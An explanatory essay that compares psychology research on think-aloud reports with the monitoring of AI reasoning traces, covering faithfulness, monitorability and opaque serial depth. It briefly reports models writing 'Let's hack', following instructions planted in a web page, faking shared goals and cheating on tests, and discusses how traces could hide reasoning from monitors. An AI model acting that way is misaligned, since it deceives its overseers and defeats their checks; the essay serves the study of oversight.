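# What Research on Human Think-Aloud Reports Implies for Monitoring AI Reasoning Traces

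## Think-aloud protocols, reasoning traces and the two ways they can mislead

A think-aloud protocol is the recorded and transcribed speech of a person who has agreed to say their thoughts while doing a task. A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text that an AI language model writes between a question and its final answer. Psychologists have for decades used protocols to study how people solve problems, and AI developers now read traces for signs of error or misbehavior. On the page the two can look alike. Ericsson and Simon (1998), in *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*, two psychologists who did much to establish the think-aloud method, give these fragments from someone multiplying 24 by 36 in their head:

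> "carry the 2" … "fourteen" … "one forty four" … "let's see" … "seven twenty"

A model's trace on a similar problem, 27 × 34, might run as follows (this one is made up):

> I need 27 × 34. 27 × 30 = 810 and 27 × 4 = 108, so the total is 918. Let me check by splitting the other number. 34 × 20 = 680 and 34 × 7 = 238, so the total is 918, which matches.

The human fragments leave out "six times four" and make sense only to someone who knows the schoolbook method. Six times four is 24, so the person carries the 2. Six times two, plus the 2, is 14, which gives 144, and thirty times 24 is 720. The invented trace is tidier and includes a check, but its tidiness doesn't prove that the model calculated the answer that way.

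A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to estimate which token (a word or piece of a word) is likely to come next in a passage. To write, the model picks one token, adds it to the passage, and runs again. A fixed number of processing layers produces each token by doing arithmetic on long lists of numbers, and only the tokens are readable. Around 2022, researchers found that models solve more hard problems when prompted to write out intermediate steps. Developers train reasoning models to write these steps, called a trace, before answering, mostly by rewarding correct final answers. A monitor is a person or, usually, another model that reads the trace and judges whether something is wrong.

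### From trained introspection to verbal reports as data

Doubts about such reports are older than experimental psychology. In 1830 the philosopher Auguste Comte objected that a thinker cannot split in two, one half reasoning while the other watches. The first experimental psychologists took the objection seriously but still relied on introspection, which they treated as a skill that needs long practice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wilhelm Wundt reportedly disregarded reports from observers with fewer than 50,000 practice trials, and Edward Titchener wrote a 1,600-page training manual. William James agreed with Comte about reports given during a thought and recommended reporting immediately afterwards. Wundt answered that observing simple processes, such as seeing red, leaves them more or less unchanged, and that psychologists should study complex ones by other means.

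Trained introspectors still disagreed, for example about whether thought can occur without mental images, and psychologists had no shared way to find out who was wrong. Watson (1913), in *Psychology as the Behaviorist Views it*, complained that when one psychologist failed to reproduce another's finding, psychologists blamed the observer's "untrained" introspection, whereas a physicist would have suspected the apparatus. He wanted psychology to predict and control behavior and to leave out consciousness. Behaviorism largely won, and introspection was marginal in the 1920s and 1930s.

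Watson (1920), in *Is Thinking Merely the Action of Language Mechanisms?*, thought psychologists could learn more by having subjects think aloud about specific problems than by introspection. He tried this with a visiting colleague who had come across a strange curved pan on a stand in Watson's lodgings. Over several days the colleague guessed that it was an invalid's table, a failed invention or something for weighing a baby, before remembering that the landlord's wife was a hairdresser and realizing that the curve fitted a customer's neck. Watson compared the false starts to those of a rat in a maze. The method differed from introspection because the colleague talked about the pan, whereas an introspector would have had to describe the experience of being puzzled by it.

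Later researchers turned this into a method. In the 1940s Adriaan de Groot had strong chess players think aloud while choosing a move in positions they had never seen, and from the late 1950s Allen Newell and Herbert Simon made think-aloud protocols central evidence in the study of problem solving. *Protocol Analysis as a Task for Artificial Intelligence* (Waterman and Newell, 1971) describes the procedure. The subject talks while working, someone transcribes the tape, and an analyst infers the underlying information processes from the content. For puzzles in which letters stand for digits, the analyst drew a graph in which each node was a state of knowledge (say, that D is 5) and each branch was the operation that led to the next state. Because this work was slow and depended on the analyst's judgment, Waterman and Newell wrote a program, PAS-I, to derive such graphs from transcripts automatically.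 PAS-I resembles today's trace monitors, but it only described the reasoning and did not check it for problems.

*Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980) defended the practice at a time when many psychologists still dismissed all verbal reports as introspection. Ericsson and Simon proposed treating a report exactly like a response time or an eye movement, as something the subject produced and a theory must explain, which does not require believing the report. Suppose an experimenter asks whether a subject used subgoals and the subject says yes. The answer is weak evidence, because a person could easily say yes without consulting any memory of the solution. If the subject instead describes a specific subgoal that fits both the problem and the other evidence of how the solution went, the report is hard to explain unless the subject really used that subgoal. Ericsson and Simon supported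 this approach with a model in which people can reliably report what they are attending to (heeded information) and must guess at the rest.

### Reactivity and veridicality

*The validity of verbal protocols* (Russo, Johnson and Stephens, 1989) identifies two ways a protocol can mislead, and the same division works for model traces.

One is *reactivity*, which occurs when having to report on a task changes how someone does it or the result. Someone adding long numbers aloud might lose a carried digit that they would have kept in silence. To test for reactivity, experimenters compare the speakers with a control group that does the same task silently. A difference in accuracy shows that talking had an effect, while Russo and colleagues regard a difference only in time as seldom important. The counterpart for a model is a no-trace condition, in which it must answer without first writing out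 its reasoning. Psychologists hope to find no reactivity because they want to study the silent process, whereas developers have models write traces because the writing changes the answer.

Think-aloud reports can also mislead by lacking *veridicality*, which is how accurately a report reflects the actual process. "Carry the 2" is veridical if the person did carry a 2. A report can leave out something that influenced the process (*omission*), as when a chess player rejects a move at a glance and never mentions it. It can also describe a step or reason that did not occur (*fabrication*), as when someone who simply saw the answer to an anagram reports having tried the vowels first. Russo and colleagues considered fabrication usually the more serious of the two, since an invented step enters the analysis as if it were genuine. For a safety monitor, omission is plausibly more serious, because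 the missing step may be what the monitor was meant to detect, whereas an invented step wastes its attention.

Veridicality is much harder to test than reactivity. The ideal test would compare the report with a complete and valid record of the thought process, but no such record exists. Eye movements and the moves in a puzzle are the nearest substitutes, but both are coarser than speech. Russo and colleagues concluded that researchers should check the validity of protocols empirically rather than rely on any theory, including Ericsson and Simon's, to guarantee it.

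### The case for monitoring chains of thought

In July 2025, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) brought the corresponding argument for AI systems to a wide audience. The paper, by some forty researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, argues that readable traces give developers an unusual chance to catch misbehavior, and that developers could easily lose that chance.

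They give two reasons why traces might reveal what a monitor needs. The first is necessity. In a Transformer, the design used in nearly all leading models, information moves only upward through the layers while the model computes a token. A result from a late layer can reach an early layer only if the model writes a token and then reads it. So any sufficiently long chain of dependent steps has to pass through the text, which serves as the model's working memory. Models also learn from human writing, so by default they use the words in that text much as people do. If the most dangerous acts, such as a sophisticated cyberattack or a model copying itself out of its developer's control, require long planning, some of that planning should be readable in the trace.

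The second reason is propensity, meaning that models often write out their reasoning even when they don't need to. Researchers have found traces containing "Let's hack" and "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to", the latter from a model that had followed instructions planted in a web page. Traces have also exposed models that were pretending to share their developers' goals, and tests that measured the wrong thing because of a bug. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much of this success depends on necessity and how much on propensity. Propensity is less reliable, because a model that learns someone is reading its traces might stop writing out reasoning it doesn't need to.

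Even when a task requires a model to reason in its trace, only some of the reasoning has to appear there, and the incriminating part could stay in the model's layers. Some harmful acts may need little reasoning, especially once people routinely trust AI systems with high-stakes work. "Chain of Thought Monitorability" therefore warns that when a task does not require a trace, monitoring can catch some misbehavior, but a clean trace is not strong evidence of safety. It recommends using monitoring in addition to other safety methods, not in place of any of them.

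This fragility comes from how models are trained and designed. When developers reward only the final answer, training doesn't directly push the trace to look good, so the trace may contain things that the model's polished output would not. Rewarding the trace itself for being short, valid or inoffensive might change this, as might indirect pressure, such as human raters seeing the traces and preferring pleasant ones. Much longer training on outcomes alone could make the traces drift away from readable English. Some experimental designs also let a model reason through many steps internally, without producing any text. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed norms based on much of this, including that developers should, other things equal, avoid training traces to "look nice". Both documents allow for exceptions, since supervising the reasoning directly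 might make models safer.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) notes that recent frontier models can do more without a reasoning trace, which already casts doubt on the future of monitoring. But the paper also reports that training a model explicitly for monitorability made it easier to monitor, though it is not yet known how well the gains survive further training or deliberate evasion.

### Faithfulness and monitorability

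*Faithfulness* is how accurately a reasoning trace reflects the computation that produced the answer. It is the counterpart of veridicality in human reports. For example, a model might be given a question with a note saying that a professor favors option C. If the model picks C because of the note but writes a trace that derives C from the facts, the trace is unfaithful because it both omits the real cause of the answer and invents a false one.

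*Monitorability* is how well a monitor can predict a specified property of a model's behavior from what the monitor is shown, such as the model's reasoning trace. For example, a coding model is monitorable for cheating on its tests if a monitor can tell from the trace whether it cheated. Monitorability depends on both the monitor and the property, so a model may be monitorable for cheating but not for bias, or by a strong monitor but not by a weak one. The definition is practical because researchers can check the monitor's predictions against what the model did without first working out what happened inside the model.

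A reasoning trace can misreport how a model worked and still be useful to a monitor. For example, a model asked to repair a program so that it passes a set of tests might write that it found the fault by working through every function, which is false. It might then write that it will make the tests pass by typing in the expected outputs, and do so. The first statement would mislead anyone studying how the model finds faults, but a monitor looking for cheating needs only the second. A trace could also match the computation closely but be useless for monitoring because it is in a private shorthand that no monitor can decode.

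This is why Korbak and colleagues can accept that traces are incomplete and still want to read them. Ericsson and Simon reasoned similarly in 1980, when they asked what could have produced a report rather than whether to believe it. A specific, unprompted plan to cheat in a trace is hard to explain unless cheating played some part in the computation, much as a specific subgoal in a person's report was hard to explain unless it played some part in solving the problem. But if a plan or subgoal goes unmentioned, we can't infer that it was absent. A monitor is tested by whether it predicts behavior, a test Watson might have accepted.

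*Monitorability Is Trainable* separates three ways in which prediction can still fail. The trace may lack the information, it may contain the information in a form that humans and other models cannot easily understand, or the monitor may misjudge a clear trace. The first is the most serious, because a better monitor cannot fix it. In the worst case, I(B; T | P) = 0, where B is the behavior, T is the trace and P is the prompt. This means that a monitor that already has the prompt learns nothing more about the behavior from the trace. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes inexpensive measures for two aspects of the problem. Legibility is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether the trace contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output. Neither measure uses the model's internals, so a complete and readable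 trace could score well on both and still be a fabrication.

Psychologists have spent decades studying when reporting their thoughts changes how people do a task, what people leave out or invent, and which features of their reports accompany mistakes. The people in those studies would have kept thinking if they had stayed silent, and they seldom had a reason to deceive the experimenter. A model's writing can be part of its thinking, however, and training may one day reward concealment. Which findings about human reports, then, should change how much we trust a monitor that reads traces?

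## How a verbal report is produced, in people and in language models

Ericsson and Simon held that nobody can interpret a verbal report without at least a rough theory of how people produce one. They deliberately limited the theory in their 1980 paper to assumptions about memory that most researchers already shared, so that people who disagreed about thinking could still agree on how to read a transcript. The theory also helps us ask what information a language model has available to report, how that information gets into words, and what happens to the rest.

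### What a person can report

In this theory, heeded information sits in short-term memory, which holds perhaps four familiar items, and new items push out old ones. Long-term memory is enormous and lasting but slow. Following an association from one memory to another takes at least several hundred milliseconds, and storing a new item takes eight to ten seconds. A person can therefore say at once what they are heeding now, but they have to retrieve anything older from long-term memory, and retrieval sometimes fails.

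Someone multiplying 17 by 45 may at different moments hold in mind the 45, the 7, a carried 3, the first partial product 315 and the total 765, and could say any of them aloud. An adult adding 3 and 4 holds in mind the two digits, the plus sign and then the 7, which is retrieved from long-term memory rather than calculated. The retrieval leaves behind only its result, so a person who has to explain how they got 7 has no intermediate step to report. Recognizing a face or a word, which can take as little as 50 milliseconds, works the same way. In general, we should expect people to report steps that last a second or two, but not shorter ones.

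Practice can make a mental step impossible to report. Ericsson and Simon compare a well-practiced skill to a computer program after compilation, which runs about ten times faster but no longer exposes its intermediate results. In one 1966 experiment they cite, people learned pairs of items, mostly with the help of a linking item from an earlier list. A group that practiced for ten extra trials reported such links significantly less often. Because of this *automation*, a beginner may be able to describe a step that an expert can't. But Ericsson and Simon note in their 1998 paper that experts still voice a good deal of planning and evaluation, and that this thinking contributes to their superior results.

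### Three levels of verbalization

How much a verbal report disturbs the task, and how far we can trust it, depends on the steps between attending to something and saying it. Ericsson and Simon distinguish three levels of verbalization.

At Level 1, the information a person is attending to is already in words, as when someone doing mental arithmetic murmurs the digits. Speaking should neither change the thinking nor slow it down. At Level 2, the information is in another form, such as a mental picture, and the person has to find words for it. Someone solving a sliding-tile puzzle may see the next move and then say "Move 7 up." Finding the words takes time, and the person may leave some thoughts unspoken when the puzzle gets demanding, but the sequence of thoughts should stay the same.

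At Level 3, the instructions require people to attend to more than they otherwise would. A driver who must report every traffic hazard has to check whether each thing they notice is one. A puzzle solver who must justify every move has to come up with reasons, which they may not have had. The theory predicts that such demands will change how people do the task, and in the experiments that Ericsson and Simon reviewed, the change was often for the better. The theory also predicts less accurate reports, because people will fill gaps by inference.

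An audience can turn a Level 2 report into a Level 3 report. People who explain themselves to a listener put their thoughts into full sentences, correct their wording and favor orderly methods that are easy to describe. Ericsson and Simon therefore recommend telling subjects to concentrate on the task and not to explain anything. They also recommend warm-up problems, because students in particular tend to start explaining unless they have practiced not doing so.

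### Three ways to ask about a subgoal

Suppose a researcher suspects that someone solving the tile puzzle aimed first to complete the top row. The researcher could ask, "Was completing the top row one of your subgoals?" and hear "Yes." They could ask whether the person used any subgoals, and which, and hear "Yes, I tried to complete the top row first." Or they could ask nothing and hear the person say, while working, that they are trying to complete the top row first.

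All three replies carry the same information at face value, but they differ in strength as evidence. The bare yes is the weakest. The answer to the open question is stronger because the person has to supply X, but they can still tell that the researcher wants to hear about subgoals, and an obliging person may work out a plausible one. The unprompted remark is the strongest because nothing in the situation suggested X, so the person was most likely thinking about it.

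Questions can also change what a person does next. Someone asked to name their subgoals, for example, may start using them. Asking "How did you do these tasks?" after a long series of trials is worse, because it invites the person to build a theory from scattered memories and general knowledge of how people should do such tasks, perhaps without noticing that they are theorizing.

### How a transformer produces a trace

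A transformer writes one token per *forward pass*, which is a single run through its stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a further step transforms each token's list of numbers separately. The top layer yields a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one accordingly. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the whole procedure as

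S₀ = the user's input, Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ)

where M is the model, Sₖ is the passage after k tokens and ⊕ means "add to the end." The passage is the only thing that M receives.

The way a language model produces a reasoning trace has been compared to solving a problem on a whiteboard while losing your memory every ten seconds. In each interval you can read the board, think, and add one word. You would write down results you will need later, leave out most of the thinking behind them, and perhaps use abbreviations that only you understand.

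The comparison slightly overstates how much a model loses between passes. The same tokens always give the same internal results, so models store these results and later passes can look them up, including results that were never written out. But information only moves up through the layers, so a chain of unwritten steps must still end at the last layer. If a model working on 17 × 45 writes "315," the next pass can start from that number at the first layer and use every layer for the next step. The text still doesn't show how the model got 315, just as a person's report doesn't show how they added 3 + 4.

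This is the basis for Korbak and colleagues' distinction between needing to write reasoning out and tending to do so. Whether a model needs to depends on the model and the task. A small model may be unable to multiply 17 by 45 without writing the intermediate product 315, while a larger one could give 765 outright but writes 315 anyway because the worked examples it learned from included that step. The two traces may be identical, but the larger model's trace is more fragile, since a training penalty on length could remove the step without making any answers wrong. Korbak and colleagues point out that the usual tests of faithfulness don't distinguish the two cases.

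Even when a model needs to write out its reasoning, its architecture guarantees only that the text contains the information. Whether people can read it depends on the model's habit of using words as they do, which Korbak and colleagues call a natural language prior.

### Opaque serial depth

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, give the argument from necessity a numerical measure. *Opaque serial depth* is the length of the longest chain of computation that a system can carry out without passing through anything readable. They measure it by breaking the computation into simple operations with at most two inputs each and counting the operations along the longest path. Operations that can happen in parallel count as one step. For example, adding eight numbers takes three steps, because adding in pairs leaves four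 sums, then two, then one. Adding n numbers takes about log₂ n steps.

The same function can have many such layouts, or circuits, so the definition takes the shallowest:

Depth(f) = min over circuits C of (max over paths P in C of length(P))

Here f is the function that the network computes between one readable point and the next. The circuits must be of reasonable size, because a huge table of stored answers would make any function look shallow. Nobody knows how to find the shallowest circuit for a real model, so published figures are upper bounds. For the Google Gemma 3 models that Brown-Cohen and colleagues analyzed, these range from 4,490 for the smallest model to 11,662 for the largest.

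The measure is most useful for comparing designs. In the table, L is the number of layers, T the number of tokens, D the length of the lists of numbers, and R the number of reasoning steps.

| Design | Where information can travel unread | Depth grows in proportion to |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | Up through the layers once | L(log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network | Up through the layers and along from token to token | (L + T) log D |
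| Latent reasoning (the model feeds its top layer back into the bottom one instead of writing tokens) | Up through all the layers again at every reasoning step | L · R(log T + log D) |
| Unreadable memory that persists between sessions | From one session to the next | No limit set by L, T or D |

*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule of thumb for the depth of a standard transformer: L × (4 log₂ D + log₂ T + 17), with the logarithms rounded up. L is the number of layers, D is the length of the model's lists of numbers, and T is the number of tokens in the passage. A model with 60 layers, lists of 4,096 numbers and a passage of 131,072 tokens would have a depth of about 60 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 4,920. Doubling the length of the lists adds only 240, whereas doubling the layers doubles the depth. If the same model reasoned for 1,000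 steps without writing tokens, its depth would be almost five million. Sheffield and colleagues found no openly available model with a written chain of thought whose depth exceeds 17,000, and depth in such models has grown slowly for years.

These figures depend heavily on what counts as readable. DiffusionGemma, another Google model, drafts a block of text all at once and revises it over many steps. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) reports that the model's depth is 28.6 times that of the comparable ordinary model if the intermediate drafts are unreadable, and 1.1 times if they are readable. Sheffield and colleagues count text as readable if the model first learned to produce it by imitating human material, and if developers haven't since added new symbols or turned the tokens into a code for something else. Developers can apply this rule before training begins, but a trace that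 drifts into gibberish during training still counts as readable. The measure shows how much unwritten reasoning a model could do, and we need other tests to find out how much it does.

The question became practical in September 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, whose traces are substantially less monitorable than those of earlier OpenAI models. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said that the depth of its frontier models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues note that Astra could still be two or three times as deep as the models just before it, and that greater depth may have contributed to the decline in monitorability, though the cause is unclear. That month, Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) called on AI companies to publish independently verified depth figures, including for strong models they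 use only internally.

### How far the analogy holds

A forward pass most closely matches an automated process in people, since both produce a result without any steps to report. Training can also imitate the effect of practice. Researchers have taught models to do in one pass several steps that the models previously wrote out, much as the people who kept practicing their pairs stopped reporting the links. Opaque serial depth doesn't reflect this change, because the model has no more layers than before, but a test of what the model can do without a trace might. Experts could often once report the steps they have since automated, and beginners can still describe them, whereas much of what happens in a forward pass may never have been expressed in words.

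Human think-aloud reports and model traces differ most in what the words are for. A person who says "315" also has 315 in short-term memory and would still have it if they kept quiet, so their speech is mostly a by-product. If someone deletes 315 from a model's trace, later passes have to work it out again or do without it. Levy and colleagues observe that people use scratch paper to supplement their memory, whereas tokens are all that a model carries from one pass to the next. A trace is therefore more like working on paper than like thinking aloud. This helps the monitor, because a model that leaves out a result it needs may get the answer wrong, while a person can leave out the same result without affecting their answer.

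The advantage exists only if the model uses what it wrote. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) points out that later passes may ignore the trace, and proposes a test. Researchers would compare the model's direct answer with its answers after four different traces: its own, a correct one they supply, a slightly corrupted one, and an irrelevant one of the same length. If the corruption doesn't change the answer, the model probably wasn't relying on that part of the text.

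Text that a model relies on may still be a poor explanation. Levy and colleagues illustrate this with the Catalan numbers, a sequence in which each number depends on all the earlier ones. A program that writes 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 and then 42 needs every number on the list, yet the list doesn't show the rule. Another program could add 10 to each number when it writes, giving 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, and subtract 10 when it reads. It would work equally well, but a reader who took the numbers at face value would be wrong about all of them. A model could in principle use English words this way. Levy and colleagues suggest that it might not, because an elaborate code would go against the patterns in its training text or use up computation, but they regard the question as open.

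The three levels are hard to apply to a trace. A model's internal state is numerical, so every token involves some recoding, which suggests Level 2. But many traces consist of full, orderly sentences, which in a person would suggest Level 3 and an imagined listener. We can't draw that conclusion about a model. Most of the text it learned from was written for readers, so its style is a much weaker clue to how it produced the trace.

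The advice about questions applies better to language models. Asking a model afterwards whether a hint influenced its answer is a directed probe, and the model can produce a plausible reply from general knowledge. An unprompted mention of the hint in the trace is better evidence, but it is weaker than the same remark from a person, because training may have made such remarks common whether or not they reflect what the model is doing.

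The human parallel does not extend to training. Ericsson and Simon readily accept that culture shapes a protocol, since speakers learn their vocabulary and methods from other people. But nobody adjusts a speaker's brain after each problem to make whatever they said before a correct answer more likely, which is roughly what reinforcement learning does to a model. Developers can also train directly for how the trace looks. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) report in *Position* that the Chinese company DeepSeek built a model whose traces mixed English and Chinese, and that the model became less accurate when DeepSeek retrained it on carefully chosen English traces.

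### The objection that tokens are not thoughts

Kambhampati and colleagues think the comparison with human thinking is a mistake. They accept that intermediate tokens improve answers, but deny that this gives users any reason to read the tokens as reasoning, and they recommend checking the answer itself instead. One of their examples is the "aha" that DeepSeek's researchers admired in a trace. A person says "aha" when something in their mind has just changed, but they argue that after a model writes it, the model's next pass differs from the last only in having one more token in its input.

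Their main evidence comes from models trained to find paths through mazes. Each training example contained a maze, a step-by-step record of a standard search algorithm solving it, and the resulting path. Because the records followed strict rules, the researchers could check whether the models' own traces were valid. Valid traces were only loosely associated with correct paths. The researchers then trained models on swapped records, pairing each maze with the search record of a different maze. These models did at least as well as the others. Accuracy dropped only when the training data mixed correct and swapped records, which suggests that the models benefited from a consistent pattern rather than from what the records meant.

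Trace length was just as unreliable. A model trained on complicated mazes often wrote extremely long traces for trivial grids with no walls. This result is a reason for psychologists to be cautious about treating trace length as a counterpart of human thinking time, an idea that *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) also treats with caution. *Beyond Semantics* (2025), a related paper from the same group, concludes that it is unwise to depend on traces for safety monitoring until there is better evidence that they correspond to what happens inside the model.

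The maze experiments show that a trace can help a model without meaning what it appears to mean, but they don't show that this is usual. The models learned from traces that the researchers had deliberately made meaningless, and maze records aren't ordinary language, so the models had no natural language prior to keep the words tied to their normal meanings. In another experiment, the group fine-tuned general-purpose language models to answer questions, and those trained on incorrect traces did better than those trained on correct ones. This result is harder to dismiss, although those traces also came from the researchers and not from the models' own attempts to solve problems.

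Some evidence also supports the other side. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) reports that the benefit of a trace comes from its content and not its length, as we would expect if models use the facts and intermediate results they write down. The paper's pilot also shows why such experiments are difficult. The researchers had a model write wordier versions of 335 traces, and every version began with a token that the model would not have produced under its usual prompt. A model's response to an altered trace may therefore reveal little about how it uses the traces it normally writes.

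The "aha" argument is right about the word itself, but it doesn't justify dismissing the trace. One added token can redirect everything that follows, so a "wait" that leads to a check has had an effect, whatever we call it. For a monitor, the useful part is the specific content that comes next, such as a plan to edit the test file, which it can compare with what the model then does. Kambhampati and colleagues do not rule out readable reasoning in traces, but they say the readability may be accidental and may fade as developers train more heavily on outcomes. Korbak and colleagues also worry that it may fade, but if today's readability comes from the natural language prior, it is not accidental, and developers can try to preserve it.

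## Does thinking aloud change how people solve problems?

Ericsson and Simon theorized in 1980 that simply thinking aloud should not change people's answers, but that having to explain their thinking might. At the time, only a handful of experiments had compared thinking aloud with working silently. Thirty years later, there were enough to test both predictions.

### The average effect

In *Do procedures for verbal reporting of thinking have to be reactive?*, Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011) combined 94 studies that included a silent control, with nearly 3,500 participants. The average correlation between plain thinking aloud and performance was r = −.03, statistically indistinguishable from zero, and it remained so after the researchers allowed for other factors, such as whether the task was mainly visual. People who had to describe or explain their thoughts and actions did better than the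 silent groups. Every kind of reporting tended to make tasks take longer.

To see how small −.03 is, we can convert it to d, the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations. For groups of equal size,

d = 2r / √(1 − r²) = −0.06 / √0.9991 ≈ −0.06

If half of all participants solve a problem, this would mean that about 48.5% of the speakers and 51.5% of the silent group solve it. More recent experiments are consistent with this. Wurgaft and colleagues found 53% correct in silence and 49% aloud, and Byrd and colleagues detected no effect.

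Hertzum and Holmegaard (2013), in *Thinking Aloud in the Presence of Interruptions and Time Constraints*, break the meta-analysis down further. It included 47 studies of plain thinking aloud, with as many as 1,995 people, and 27 studies of explanation, with 875 people. With 1,995 people, chance would typically move the average correlation by no more than about .04 in either direction, so a large average effect is very unlikely. Ericsson was testing his own theory in the meta-analysis, but the result for plain thinking aloud is close enough to zero that a few debatable choices about which studies to include would probably not change it much.

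However, an average effect near zero could mean that speaking makes little difference on any task, or that it helps on some tasks and hurts on others. Researchers usually collect protocols from one task at a time, so they need to know which is true.

### Four tasks and a silent control

Two decades earlier, Russo and colleagues had found 14 previous experiments that compared silence with properly instructed thinking aloud. Of the seven designed mainly to test the method, four found some reactivity, mostly longer times. The other seven had checked for reactivity only in passing, usually with fewer people and problems, and found none. Russo and colleagues also worried that researchers who found their protocols reactive might have dropped the project without publishing.

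For their own experiment, they recruited 24 students, who each came for five two-hour sessions. In the first session, the students practiced all the reporting methods on a number puzzle. In each of the other four, they did a different task under a different condition: in silence, thinking aloud, or giving one of two kinds of report after each problem. Each of these four sessions had 10 practice problems and 45 that counted, and students earned five cents for every correct answer.

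One task was to add three three-digit numbers mentally, a column at a time from the right, without going back. Another was to rearrange five letters, such as GORRI, into a word (rigor). In the third, students had to pick which of two gambles had the higher expected payoff, such as a 32% chance of $6.90 or a 54% chance of $4.30. This takes two multiplications: 0.32 × $6.90 is about $2.21 and 0.54 × $4.30 is about $2.32, so the second gamble is slightly better. The fourth task was Raven's matrices, an intelligence test in which people choose the figure that completes a three-by-three pattern.

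| Task | What the theory suggested | Accuracy when thinking aloud | Average time for correct answers, silent and aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental addition | Some risk, because of the heavy load on short-term memory | Down 14 points | 14.8 and 15.9 seconds (7% longer) |
| Anagrams | No change in accuracy | No reliable change | 14.2 and 20.4 seconds (44% longer) |
| Gambles | No change in accuracy | Up 20 points | 33.8 and 41.2 seconds (22% longer) |
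| Raven's matrices | Some risk, because people must put pictures into words | No reliable change | 35.8 and 38.4 seconds (7% longer) |

The result for gambles fits the theory least well. People can hold numbers and products in verbal form, and the speakers had standard instructions, so talking should not have changed their choices. The drop in addition performance is easier to explain, since Ericsson and Simon had warned that speaking could disrupt tasks that fill short-term memory. Raven's matrices were the only task with no reliable change in accuracy or time (the 7% differences could be due to chance), even though the task had seemed at risk of disruption.

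Averaged over the four tasks, accuracy did not differ reliably between the speakers and the silent students. Talking would have seemed harmless from that average alone.

The experiment has two weaknesses. First, each student did each task under only one condition, so every accuracy figure is based on 270 problems but only six students. The analysis accounted for differences in students' overall ability, but six students who happened to be good at multiplication could still explain part of a 20-point gain. Second, the first session included practice with a method that asked students to explain why they had looked where they did. If some of them kept explaining, that may account for part of the gain on gambles. Accuracy did not change after students used this method in a later session (75.6% before, 74.9% after), but Russo and colleagues could not rule out an effect of the initial practice.

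### Why speaking might help or hurt

Russo and colleagues proposed four causes of reactivity, and more than one can operate at once. The most obvious is that speaking takes effort. A speaker has to form the words, remember to keep talking, and expand private shorthand into something a listener could follow. If the task leaves enough spare capacity, talking slows the speaker slightly at most. If it doesn't, the speaker must either put less effort into the task, which makes the protocol reactive, or stop talking for a while, which leaves a gap in the protocol.

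Thinking aloud may also help people remember intermediate results, such as a subtotal, because they hear themselves say them. People often remember items better when they have heard them, and it makes little difference whether they or the experimenter said them. Over many problems, speaking may help people learn by giving them a chance to notice what they are doing and find a better method. This seems most likely for tasks such as anagrams, which people can approach in many ways.

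Finally, speakers know that someone will hear their mistakes. Multiplying probabilities by payoffs is tedious, and people who work silently may estimate instead. With an experimenter listening, they might do the full calculation. This would explain why speakers were slower but more accurate on the gambles, a result that Russo and colleagues found in only one of their 16 combinations of task and reporting method. They thought competition for effort was a more likely cause of the drop in accuracy on the addition task. They offered both explanations as speculation because they had not designed the experiment to separate the causes.

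The motivation explanation also complicates the use of a silent group as the control. If people try harder when someone is listening, then thinking aloud changes how they work compared with working silently in a laboratory. But a person making an important decision at work may also expect others to see their mistakes, so the speakers' thinking could be closer to everyday thinking than the silent group's. Russo and colleagues raised this possibility but didn't try to settle it.

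### Reports given afterwards

Reactivity can occur even when people report their thoughts only after finishing a problem. Russo and colleagues found that students who knew they would have to report afterwards also performed differently from the silent group on some tasks. These students may have tried harder, learned from going over each problem, or memorized a few steps to have something to say.

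Students who could see only their answer also gave less complete reports, with fewer statements than students who had spoken during the task. The drop ranged from 25% for addition (from 10.1 statements per problem to 7.6) to 74% for Raven's matrices (from 17.7 to 4.6). In addition, they made 82% fewer statements about the earliest inferences but only 30% fewer about the last ones before the answer, perhaps because one small sum is easy to confuse with another.

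Students who were shown the problem again made 13.3 statements per addition problem, more than the students who had spoken while adding. They could easily have been redoing the sum and describing that instead of recalling how they first did it. Without a record of their original thinking, we can't say how many of the extra statements were fabrications. Tasks with a standard procedure are the easiest to reconstruct in this way, and Russo and colleagues advised against using the original problem as a reminder.

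### Differences between people and settings

Even on a single task, the effect of thinking aloud can depend on the person. *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition* (Double and Birney, 2019) describes an experiment by Fox and Charness in which older adults who thought aloud scored an average of 11 IQ points higher on Raven's matrices. Younger adults did not benefit, and thinking aloud had no effect on three other tasks, including mental multiplication. Fox and Charness suspected that speaking helps older people ignore irrelevant information, but they found no evidence for this when they tested it.

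Some of the apparent effect of speaking could also come from the experimenter's presence. Ali and Peebles (2013) tested this in *Reactivity effects of concurrent verbalisation during a graph comprehension task*. They asked 60 students to interpret six line graphs, each relating three variables, such as maize yield, plant density and nitrogen level. One group thought aloud with the experimenter in the room, a second thought aloud alone, a third thought aloud and then summarized what they had understood, and a fourth studied each graph silently before giving an interpretation. The silent group interpreted more graphs correctly than the group that thought aloud with the experimenter present. Students who spoke alone or added a summary did about as badly as that group, so neither the experimenter's presence nor the lack of a final summary seems to explain the difference.

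Everything on a graph stays in view and is fairly easy to put into words, so we would not expect speaking to do harm on this task. With only 15 students in each group, the size of the effect is uncertain. But the students were told to think aloud and not to explain, so the usual defense, that reactivity comes from asking for explanations, is hard to apply.

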